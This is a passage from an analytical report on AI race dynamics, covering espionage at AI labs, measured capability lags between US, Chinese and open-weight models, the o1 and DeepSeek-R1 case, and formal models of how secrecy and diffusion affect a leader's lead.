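If Buckmaster is right, a competitor learned of a method before its inventors could publish it and used it within days. That would be the closest thing in the public record to the kind of leak that worries people who want to keep AI breakthroughs secret, although the method was mathematical, not a way to build better AI. Even if OpenAI is right, a rumour passed from one group to another while the work was unpublished.

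An outsider probably could not find out which account is correct. Google could reconstruct Ding's uploads a year and a half later because its network had recorded them. OpenAI can presumably check what its agents read, since they run on computers it controls, but it does not have a record of every conversation its researchers had. Someone who passes on a remark about a colleague's work may not know it was confidential, and may have forgotten it by the time anyone asks.

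### How developers have responded

Several companies have started to treat espionage by foreign states as a normal business risk. According to a Financial Times investigation from November 2026, summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. The company has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and it separates visitor rooms from private meeting rooms.

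Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. It also has a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. In its filing to go public, the company said that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure its employees. At Meta, the team working on superintelligence has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

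These measures are suited to the incidents involving insiders. Closer monitoring might have caught Ding in weeks instead of months, and locked-off rooms make it harder to plant a microphone. Screening, monitoring and separate areas for sensitive teams roughly match ISL3 in RAND's study, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders. They fall well short of ISL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states.

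They also do little about the other routes. A former intelligence officer can't stop a researcher from taking a job at a rival company, or a customer from saving a model's answers. The officer might reduce rumours by persuading researchers to be more careful about what they say at parties, but such habits are hard to enforce.

Toner worries that companies will use the threat of theft as an excuse to tell governments and the public too little. She wants them to disclose their safety test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, and their reasons for thinking their precautions are good enough. She argues that this information overlaps very little with the trade secrets rivals want.

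That seems right for most of Toner's list, but she also wants companies to report their progress in automating their own research. A competitor could learn a good deal from this about how far ahead the leader was, and perhaps which approach was working. To address this, Toner suggests that some information could go only to the government or to an outside auditor who works at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, though each auditor would be one more person who knows the secret.

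### Why known incidents don't give a rate

Employees have copied AI developers' files, hackers have read their internal messages, and customers appear to have collected a model's answers on a large scale. These cases are good evidence that a company trying to keep a breakthrough secret would face all three risks.

It is much harder to say how often developers lose ideas, because nobody knows what share of the losses they notice. Suppose five thefts of ideas have come to light. The total would be about 15 if companies discover one theft in three, but about 250 if they discover one in 50. Better monitoring could make the problem appear to grow, since a company that starts searching its records will find thefts it would previously have missed.

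Thefts also take time to discover. If Ding's 19 months are typical, most thefts since May 2025 are still undiscovered. The public hears about only some of the thefts that companies discover, because a developer may prefer not to tell its customers, investors and competitors about a loss. People outside OpenAI didn't know about the 2023 break-in for at least six months.

A developer couldn't tell how long its lead would last even from an accurate count of thefts. Ding's files might have saved a Chinese startup months of work but been nearly useless to OpenAI, which already has large data centres. A stolen training method might help a well-equipped rival a great deal, or not at all if the rival was about to find it anyway. One sentence describing the right idea could shorten a lead more than all of the files Ding took.

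The gap between rival developers' models is a more useful measure in one respect, because it reflects every leak that helped a follower, including those nobody noticed. But it also reflects published research, independent discoveries and differences in chips, so a small gap doesn't prove theft.

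## How far behind rivals have been

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models and the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were both roughly half a year behind the best American models. Most careful estimates fall between four and eight months. The leading American companies' models were much closer to one another, often too close to rank with tests.

These are all calendar lags, and they don't show how long any particular idea stayed secret.

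### Where the figure stands

In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's V3 model was close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. Newer estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test scores into one Capabilities Index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

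Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also measure the gap by running models through their own tests and looking for the earlier American model that did about as well. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so it makes little difference whether a study compares open with closed models or China with the United States.

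| Estimate from 2026 | Who was behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Open-weight models, overall | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, September | Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
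| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch's average for open-weight models rose from three months, for the period up to October 2025, to four months in early 2026. AISI's range for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Some of the change comes from release schedules, since the lag shrinks whenever a follower releases a good model and then grows until the next one.

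People with a stake in the race give a wider range. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, puts the gap at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Ahmed wrote in late November that the gap could be up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

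### How the choice of test changes the answer

DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro made it look about two months behind. CAISI estimated eight months, using tests, some of them unpublished, that it had chosen before seeing any results. On problems from a Princeton mathematics contest, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

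This pattern seems general. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. A likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. If so, the larger figures are closer to the truth. AISI also found GLM-5.2 further behind on long hacking exercises than on short tasks. The lag on long exercises probably matters more for safety planning, because AI research is a long task.

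Even with the same scores, the lag depends on how it is defined. In Epoch's data, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is slightly above GPT-5, then eight months old, and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. Drawing a straight line between those two models gives a lag of about seven months. scaling01 prefers fitting a smooth line because companies release models in jumps.

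Epoch's four-month figure comes from a lenient rule. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also measured an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models. The best models had been gaining 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap is nearly seven months of progress.

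Gaps given as percentages can be more misleading than gaps given in months. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of about 3% in the autumn, down from 15% early in the year. But CAISI's tests between March and the autumn showed that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so if V4 Pro had an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

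*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why two developers can seem to converge on one measure and diverge on another. It considers a leader that keeps raising its spending on compute and a follower that doesn't, while both benefit from the same better chips and algorithms. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap must eventually shrink to nothing. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is an extremely slow rate.

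For example, suppose both developers start with an error score of 100, and that halving it takes 90 times as much compute, a figure the paper derives from a standard scaling law. Suppose also that the follower's effective compute triples every year and the leader's grows twelvefold (both rates are invented). After four years the follower's score is 51 and the leader's is 22. After ten years their scores are 18 and 2. The difference has fallen from 29 points to 16, but the follower's score has gone from a little over twice the leader's to more than eight times the leader's.

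The follower has nearly caught up for users who need an assistant to be right most of the time, but it is further behind than ever for anyone who wants to run a month of research without a mistake.

### The closest rival is closer than China

The leader's closest competitor is usually another American company. Epoch's central estimates suggest that Google took the lead in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI took it in December with GPT-5.2, Google regained it in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI regained it in March with GPT-5.4 Pro.

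At the end of April 2026, OpenAI's best released model scored 159, and Google's and Anthropic's scored between 156 and 157. A three-point gap is less than three months of progress at the recent rate, and is smaller than the uncertainty on each score. Meta, which most people regarded as well behind, scored 155.

So the measured gap to the nearest competitor is at or below the bottom of the two-to-nine-month range that Greenblatt allows a company acting alone. But the figures cover only released models. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview that spring, its real position was better than its released models showed. In a later CAISI test of writing software exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model that Anthropic did release. OpenAI and Google may have had unreleased models as well, so nobody outside the companies could have known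 who was ahead.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. Four months later, on January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and explained how it had trained the model. This is the clearest case of how long a major AI idea stayed secret once the product was on sale.

OpenAI disclosed the outline of o1's method in its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a "chain of thought", a running text in which it tries steps and corrects itself. A graph showed that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also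 printed a few complete chains of thought as examples.

OpenAI withheld nearly everything an engineer would want to know next: the training algorithm, the practice problems, how it scored the model's attempts, and how much compute it used. Customers saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the rest.

Many outsiders guessed that the method was complicated. They thought perhaps a second model graded every step, or the system searched through a tree of possible solutions, as game-playing programs do. DeepSeek tried both approaches and reported in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it couldn't get either to work well at scale.

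The method that worked can be explained in a paragraph. DeepSeek took its ordinary language model, V3, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several solutions to each problem. The training procedure rewarded correct answers in the right format, and made the model more likely to produce solutions like those that scored above the average for that problem. Without being shown how to reason, the model began over thousands of rounds to write longer solutions and go back over its mistakes, and its score on AIME rose from 16% to 71%.

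This first version, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It kept about 600,000 of the resulting model's good solutions, added some 200,000 examples of other tasks, trained V3 on all of them, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 80% on AIME, slightly above the full version of o1, but was about 3 points behind o1 on Epoch's broader index. DeepSeek published the weights and the recipe, but not its training data or code.

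DeepSeek moved quickly because it had already published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1. It also had a strong model to start from, plenty of chips and engineers used to working with both. It didn't need the full four months, since it put a preview of R1 online on November 20, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. When Nature later published DeepSeek's paper, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Both statements can be true. Distillation may have improved V3, but it can't easily explain the reasoning method, because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from customers. Moonshot AI published a similar method in the same week as DeepSeek, and within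 days a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in small models for about $30. A method that cheap to reproduce was within reach of any competent laboratory with a reason to look for it.

The reason is that rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and would keep improving with scale. That was probably more useful to them than any of the details OpenAI withheld. This is the risk, described earlier, of revealing that something can be done even without revealing how.

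The secret seems to have lasted longer if one counts from when OpenAI first had the idea. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some of OpenAI's staff were excited about a project called Q\*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. The project, later renamed Strawberry, led to o1. DeepSeek's preview came a year after that report, so OpenAI had at least the beginnings of the idea for a year before a rival demonstrated it. Most of that year passed before o1 was on sale. This is a single case, and the early version of the idea may have been far from the final one, but it suggests that a company loses most of its remaining lead on such an idea when it releases the product.

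R1 is also an unusually fast case. OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released o3 in April 2025. By Epoch's figures, no Chinese model had passed o3 by December 2025. Kimi K2.5 did so in late January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. DeepSeek had already published the main idea by then, so something else must have kept Chinese companies behind.

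### Why a gap in capability is not a gap in ideas

Compute is the most obvious possible explanation for why rivals lag. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 16 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3.2. V3.2 came out four months later and still scored 3 or 4 points lower. A company with a sixteenth of its rival's compute will look as if it is missing some ideas, even if both companies know the same things.

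A company with more compute can also match a rival's results with worse methods. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from that December, have almost the same score on Epoch's index, but Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute. Epoch labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative, and five months of general progress account for some of the difference. But even if the true ratio were 20, DeepSeek would seem to have used its chips at least as efficiently as xAI, an American company near the front.

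Some of DeepSeek's efficiency may have come from better training data or from distillation, which means training on another model's answers. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat every other open-weight model at hacking but remained far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this uneven result. Distillation could bring a model close to its teacher on common tasks but leave it weaker on the hardest ones.

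Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these influences statistically in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected data on 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and estimated how each model's performance depended on its training compute, its release date and the company that made it. The release date effect represents shared progress, which benefits everybody who builds later, while the company effect represents private advantages, such as methods that others don't have.

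They found that private methods gave some companies an advantage, especially in smaller models, which those companies consistently trained more efficiently than others did. Among the most capable models, compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. Efficiency also varied widely within companies, and one model could be more than 40 times as efficient as another from the same developer.

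If this is right, perfect secrecy would protect only a modest part of a typical lead at the frontier, and a rival with enough chips could close most of the gap without stealing anything. But the most important numbers in the study are estimates, because leading companies no longer say how much compute they use. A company's average advantage over several years is also weak evidence of how much a single breakthrough could give it. If OpenAI had kept reasoning models to itself for two years, a study like this might have found a large private advantage. Instead, OpenAI released one, and most of the gain spread to other developers within months.

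### What a year of exclusive ideas is worth

Ideas can be compared with chips by estimating how much extra compute a rival would need to make up for not having them. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute language models needed to reach a given result halved every eight months, by one estimate. At that rate, a rival whose ideas were a year out of date would need about 2.8 (2^1.5) times as much compute to get the same result.

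If a leader kept a full year of such progress to itself and trained a model for $1 billion, a rival with year-old methods could match it by spending $2.8 billion. That would be a heavy expense, but several companies could afford it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has historically doubled about every six months. A rival on that path would have 2.8 times as much compute in nine months anyway.

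The result changes a good deal with the estimate:

| Estimate of progress | A year of ideas equals | Rival's cost to match a $1 billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times the compute | $2.8 billion |
| Amodei's guess, January 2025 | About 4 times | $4 billion |
| MIRI's recent estimate | About 20 times (range 2 to 200) | $20 billion |

If a year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute, a rival can largely make up for not knowing a secret by spending more. At 20 times, only a few organizations in the world could afford to make up for a one-year secret, and at 200 times none could. The newer estimates are higher but also less certain, partly because they count better training data as algorithmic progress.

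But no company has a full year of progress to itself, because much of that progress comes from published papers and from ideas that several companies find at about the same time. If private ideas accounted for half of each year's halvings in the compute required, the advantage would be equivalent to having about 1.7 times the compute on the oldest estimate and about 4.5 times on MIRI's.

These sums also assume that more compute can always replace a missing idea, but DeepSeek's models suggest it can't. By Epoch's estimates, R1 used only about a fifth more compute than V3 and scored about 6 points higher. Models that don't reason before answering have been gaining about 6 points a year, so this one idea was worth roughly a year of ordinary progress. A rival that refused to train reasoning models could have bought chips for a long time without getting the same result. The advantage from a breakthrough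 could therefore be much greater than the yearly average for as long as no rival has it.

Pilz and colleagues argue that better methods and cheaper chips let everyone reach an old level of performance for less money and let the biggest spenders reach a new one. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. While the leader keeps moving, reaching new levels of performance can preserve its advantage. When it stops to do safety work, it stays at one level of capability, and every shared improvement makes that level cheaper for others to reach.

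### When the leader speeds up

In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on interviews and internal data that its staff gathered at the company over eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

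Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. The difference could mean that older scores made Anthropic's earlier models look too weak, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other developers do. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

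When progress is faster, the same lag in months leaves a follower further behind in capability. A six-month lead equals 7 points on Epoch's index if progress is 14 points a year, and 14 points if it is 28 points a year.

Whether the follower also speeds up matters even more. Suppose a leader starts 7 points ahead and doubles its pace to 28 points a year, while the follower continues at 14. After a year the leader is 21 points ahead. The calendar lag has grown only from six months to nine, but the follower would need 18 months to cover the distance at its own pace. If both had doubled their pace, the gap would still be 7 points after a year, but the calendar lag would have shrunk to three months. Rivals can therefore appear to be catching up when the lag is measured in months, even if the capability gap hasn't narrowed.

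Rivals can't easily tell which of these situations they are in, and Anthropic seems to want to keep it that way. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might speed up its competitors. This is one of the few public signs that a leading company thinks it has private knowledge that could save a competitor months. It isn't conclusive, because a company would also want to hide ordinary commercial information, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

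The redactions also harm safety. Outsiders who want to know how much time is left must take METR's word for much of the answer. METR said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this possibility almost four months later.

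Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress as of October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

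If both accounts are right, Anthropic was extending its lead over one of its closest competitors in the autumn of 2026, and a lag measured from past releases would understate that lead. But the companies measured different things, and Google's account may already be out of date. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

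## Models of how long a lead lasts

In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that stops. The equation behind this figure gives an estimate of about 20 months if the leader could keep all its ideas from the follower.

### A follower with two sources of progress

Gan measures capability on a scale where 0 means AI can do all of a developer's machine learning engineering and 1 means it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader begins at 0 and the follower at −0.0585, which is where the leader stood six months earlier. The six-month gap is small on this scale because progress is still slow at the start of the 18-month takeoff.

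The follower's progress in a month is its own research plus what it picks up from the leader:

F_B′ = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B)

- F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and F_B′ is the speed at which the follower's capability rises.
- t is the number of months since the start.
- a_B is the speed at which the follower's own research would advance at the start if it already stood at 0. Gan sets it at about 0.0016 a month.
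- e^(γt) is the growth of the follower's research capacity, which doubles every year. Its compute doubles every six months, but Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the pace of research.
- φ(F_B)/φ(0) is how much the follower's AI helps with research, compared with AI at 0. It starts at 0.87 and would rise to 10 at the top of the scale.
- δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6%.

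If the follower overtakes the leader, it has nothing left to learn from it, and the second part of the equation becomes zero.

At the start, the follower's own research adds about 0.0014 a month. Diffusion adds 10.6% of 0.0585, or 0.0062, which is 81% of the total. Suppose the leader now stops. Working through the equation gives these figures:

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Own research per month | Diffusion per month | Diffusion's share of progress |
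|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0585 | 0.0014 | 0.0062 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.0384 | 0.0018 | 0.0041 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.0229 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0104 | 0.0027 | 0.0011 | 29% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0 | 0% |

The follower closes about 60% of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. Diffusion slows because the follower has less left to copy. The follower's own research more than doubles over the year, but that only partly makes up for the slower diffusion.

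Gan also solves a simpler version, in which the follower's own research stays at a constant speed a (Proposition 1). If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment. The formula implies that catch-up time is longer than the lag whenever the follower learns anything from the leader, and that the difference grows with the follower's dependence on the leader. A follower that relied only on its own research would need exactly six months to make up a six-month lag.

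A leader might slow down instead of stopping. Under Proposition 2, the follower can't overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. This condition is easy to meet in Gan's main scenario, because the follower's own research would run at only 13% of the leader's full speed if both had the same capability. The leader could stay ahead indefinitely with under 1% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, but 0.5% would be too little, and it would lose the lead after about 20 months.

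But slowing down shrinks the lead. If the leader slows until it is only just ahead and later finds a problem that forces it to stop completely, the follower may be only weeks behind.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan calculated the values of δ and a_B that would produce a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, rather than measuring δ. Both inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals developed over "the better part of a week". *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, on the grounds that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America.

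The lag agrees with the measurements from 2026. The year is a judgement that nobody has been able to check, because no leading developer has stopped while a follower continued.

The value of secrecy depends heavily on these two guesses. In the simpler version of the model, a follower that would need 12 months to catch up gets 94% of its progress from diffusion if it is four months behind, and would need about 67 months without diffusion. If it is six months behind, the figures are 80% and 30 months, and if it is eight months behind, they are 58% and 19 months. The estimated effect of perfect secrecy therefore more than triples within the range of lags that the AI Futures Project considers plausible. Growth in the follower's own research would shorten all three times, but Gan's follower is still only one of several cases that fit the evidence equally well.

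### What secrecy adds

In the full model, halving δ raises catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Gan doesn't report a result for δ = 0, but the equation gives about 20.3 months. Perfect secrecy therefore adds about eight months to the lead, while stopping half of the diffusion adds only about three.

Perfect secrecy has this limit because the follower keeps doing research. At its initial speed of 0.0014 a month, the follower would take 41 months to close the gap on its own. But it keeps adding chips and its AI gets better at helping, so by the twentieth month its own research is almost four times as fast as at the start. The equation is the same whether the follower rediscovers the leader's ideas or catches up using different ones.

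Zero diffusion also requires much more than good security. Diffusion here includes distillation, published papers and engineers who change jobs, so a leader that stopped every spy would still have a δ above zero.

Proposition 5 compares secrecy with measures that slow the follower's own research, such as export controls on chips. When catch-up time is twice the lag, as it is here, a 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. If catch-up time is more than twice the lag, the follower depends more on the leader, and cutting diffusion helps more.

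Slowing the follower's research and keeping the leader's ideas secret together delay catch-up by more than the sum of their separate effects. According to Gan, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, and perfect secrecy adds 8.3 months. With both, the equation gives a catch-up time of about 26 months, a gain of 14 months. When the leader keeps its secrets, the follower has to rely on its own research, so anything that slows that research causes a longer delay.

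Cutting off diffusion early also lengthens the lead. Suppose the leader continues at full speed for another six months before it stops. If diffusion continues throughout, it stops with a lead of just under 12 months. If it cuts off diffusion completely at the start of those six months, the lead is about 26 months, because the follower falls further behind while the leader is still advancing. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that slowing down while rushing to improve security might produce a larger lead over China at superhuman levels of capability. It says that China could at present get such systems right after American companies build them.

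None of these figures accounts for the drawbacks of secrecy. Gan doesn't model what the measures would cost or whether they are feasible, and strict security would slow the leader's capability work during those six months. Once the leader stops that work, security can no longer slow it, but the rules could still hinder the leader's safety research.

### Rivals with more chips

On its own, Gan's follower can do only as much research as the leader could with 1.7% of its compute. For a follower with as much compute as the leader, Gan's figure is 4.4 months. That figure already assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader, so secrecy can't lengthen it. Such a follower takes less time than its six-month lag because it repeats the leader's work with more chips than the leader had at the time.

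Gan's formula gives the following times for a follower that starts six months behind and gets no ideas from the leader:

| Follower's research compute, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4.4 months |
| Half | 6.0 months |
| A quarter | 8.0 months |
| A sixteenth | 13.4 months |
| 1.7% (Gan's main scenario) | 20.3 months |

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's training runs used a sixteenth as much compute as OpenAI's. If the same ratio held for research compute, perfect secrecy would give OpenAI about 13 months over DeepSeek, well short of 20 months. Against another American company with equal compute and a lag of two months, it would give OpenAI less than two months.

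Of the formal models, this one gives the strongest support to the argument that secrecy preserves a lead for only months to a few years. It doesn't rely on spies or careless employees, but it does assume that the rival can replace the leader's ideas with its own work at a steady rate. That assumption may be wrong if the leader has found something that nobody else would think of for years.

### One leaked idea or a steady flow

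In Gan's model, diffusion closes a tenth of the remaining gap between leader and follower every month. This is a reasonable picture of hundreds of small improvements that spread through hiring, papers and distillation. It fits a single compact idea badly, because a rival either knows the idea or doesn't. Catch-up time is twice the lag in Gan's scenario only because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so a leader whose advantage rests on one idea shouldn't count on the extra time.

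Suppose a leader has stopped all diffusion and expects the follower to catch up in 20 months. Then one idea leaks and moves the follower from six months behind to three. If this happens on the first day, the follower catches up in 13.8 months. If a leak brings the same gain in capability a year later, the follower catches up at nearly the same time, in month 14. But the later leak cuts the leader's remaining time for safety work from eight months to two.

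This example is optimistic for the leader, because one leak could also give away everything. If such a leak had a 5% chance of happening each month and ended the lead at once, the lead would last about 13 months on average, close to the 12 months under Gan's steady diffusion. But the leader would have a 26% chance of losing its lead within six months, and a little over a one in three chance of keeping it for the full 20 months. A safety plan that needs exactly a year would be nearly sure to get it under steady diffusion, but would have only about an even chance if a single leak could end the lead.

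*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives some reason to expect a leader's advantages to leak at different speeds. It argues that spies can pass on simple, abstract ideas most easily and can hardly pass on research taste. Research taste is the sense of which problems are worth working on, which people acquire by working alongside good researchers. A leader with both advantages could lose its lead in simple ideas in an afternoon but keep some of its lead in research taste for years.

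### What rivals know about each other

In Gan's model, the follower keeps to its programme regardless of what it learns about the leader. Real competitors react to such news, and economists and political scientists have studied how these reactions affect safety.

The simplest such model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its level of care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a care level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster for everyone. The model can also be run with different levels of "enmity", which is how bad it is for a team if a rival succeeds.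 At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When all the capabilities are public, the leader chooses its level of care based on its lead over the second team. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a care level of 0.3, and one that is 0.8 ahead chooses 0.8. The leader uses its whole lead for safety, which is what people who propose using a lead this way hope for, but a small lead still leaves a great deal of danger.

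When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take risks. The winner is therefore reckless only if every team happens to be weak.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 2, the formulas give a 33% risk of disaster if capabilities are private and 42% if they are public. If no team knows even its own capability, the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. But with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 1, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

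In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Two states compete, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness is high. In their main example, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

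Learning how far apart they are affects rivals in two opposing ways. They compete less if the gap is large, since the one behind has little chance of winning, but drop their precautions if it is small. If luck matters a good deal, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so the first effect outweighs the second.

In these models, public information is most dangerous when competitors are close together, as the leading American AI companies are now. People disagree about whether the race between these companies is decisive. Someone who expects the first developer through takeoff to gain a permanent advantage has more reason to worry about rivals watching each other than someone who expects several companies to share the market.

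Secrecy can also make a rival think it is further behind than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Soviet missiles. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The researchers chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it, but this one shows how a bluff that nobody can check may lead a rival to speed up instead of giving in.

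A larger lead isn't always safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied when states deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. But between bitter enemies, a state that is far behind may see deploying the technology unsafely as its only chance of winning. Secrecy that widens the gap could then make that state more dangerous.

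A leader can't use its lead for safety unless it knows it has one. A commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argued that if everyone kept their secrets, each developer would have to assume that its rivals were at least as far along, and would do as little safety work as it could justify. The Manhattan Project's scientists raced to build a bomb before Germany without knowing that Germany had decided not to build one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

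The same ignorance about rivals makes it harder for companies to stop together. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that would each like to stop if the others did. If they can't observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will give up first.

Ideally, a careful leader would keep its methods secret, know roughly where its competitors stand, and let them know enough not to panic. These aims conflict, because evidence of progress shows competitors that something is possible.

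### Warnings that inform rivals

A developer that finds a dangerous capability has a good reason to disclose it, since others can then protect themselves. But in Ding's model, a competitor takes the warning as a sign that the developer's research is advanced. Advanced developers lose more than others if the competitor speeds up, because they have a valuable lead.

The competitor also learns that the danger is real, which makes rushing look riskier. If the value of catching up outweighs that risk, some warnings lead it to speed up.

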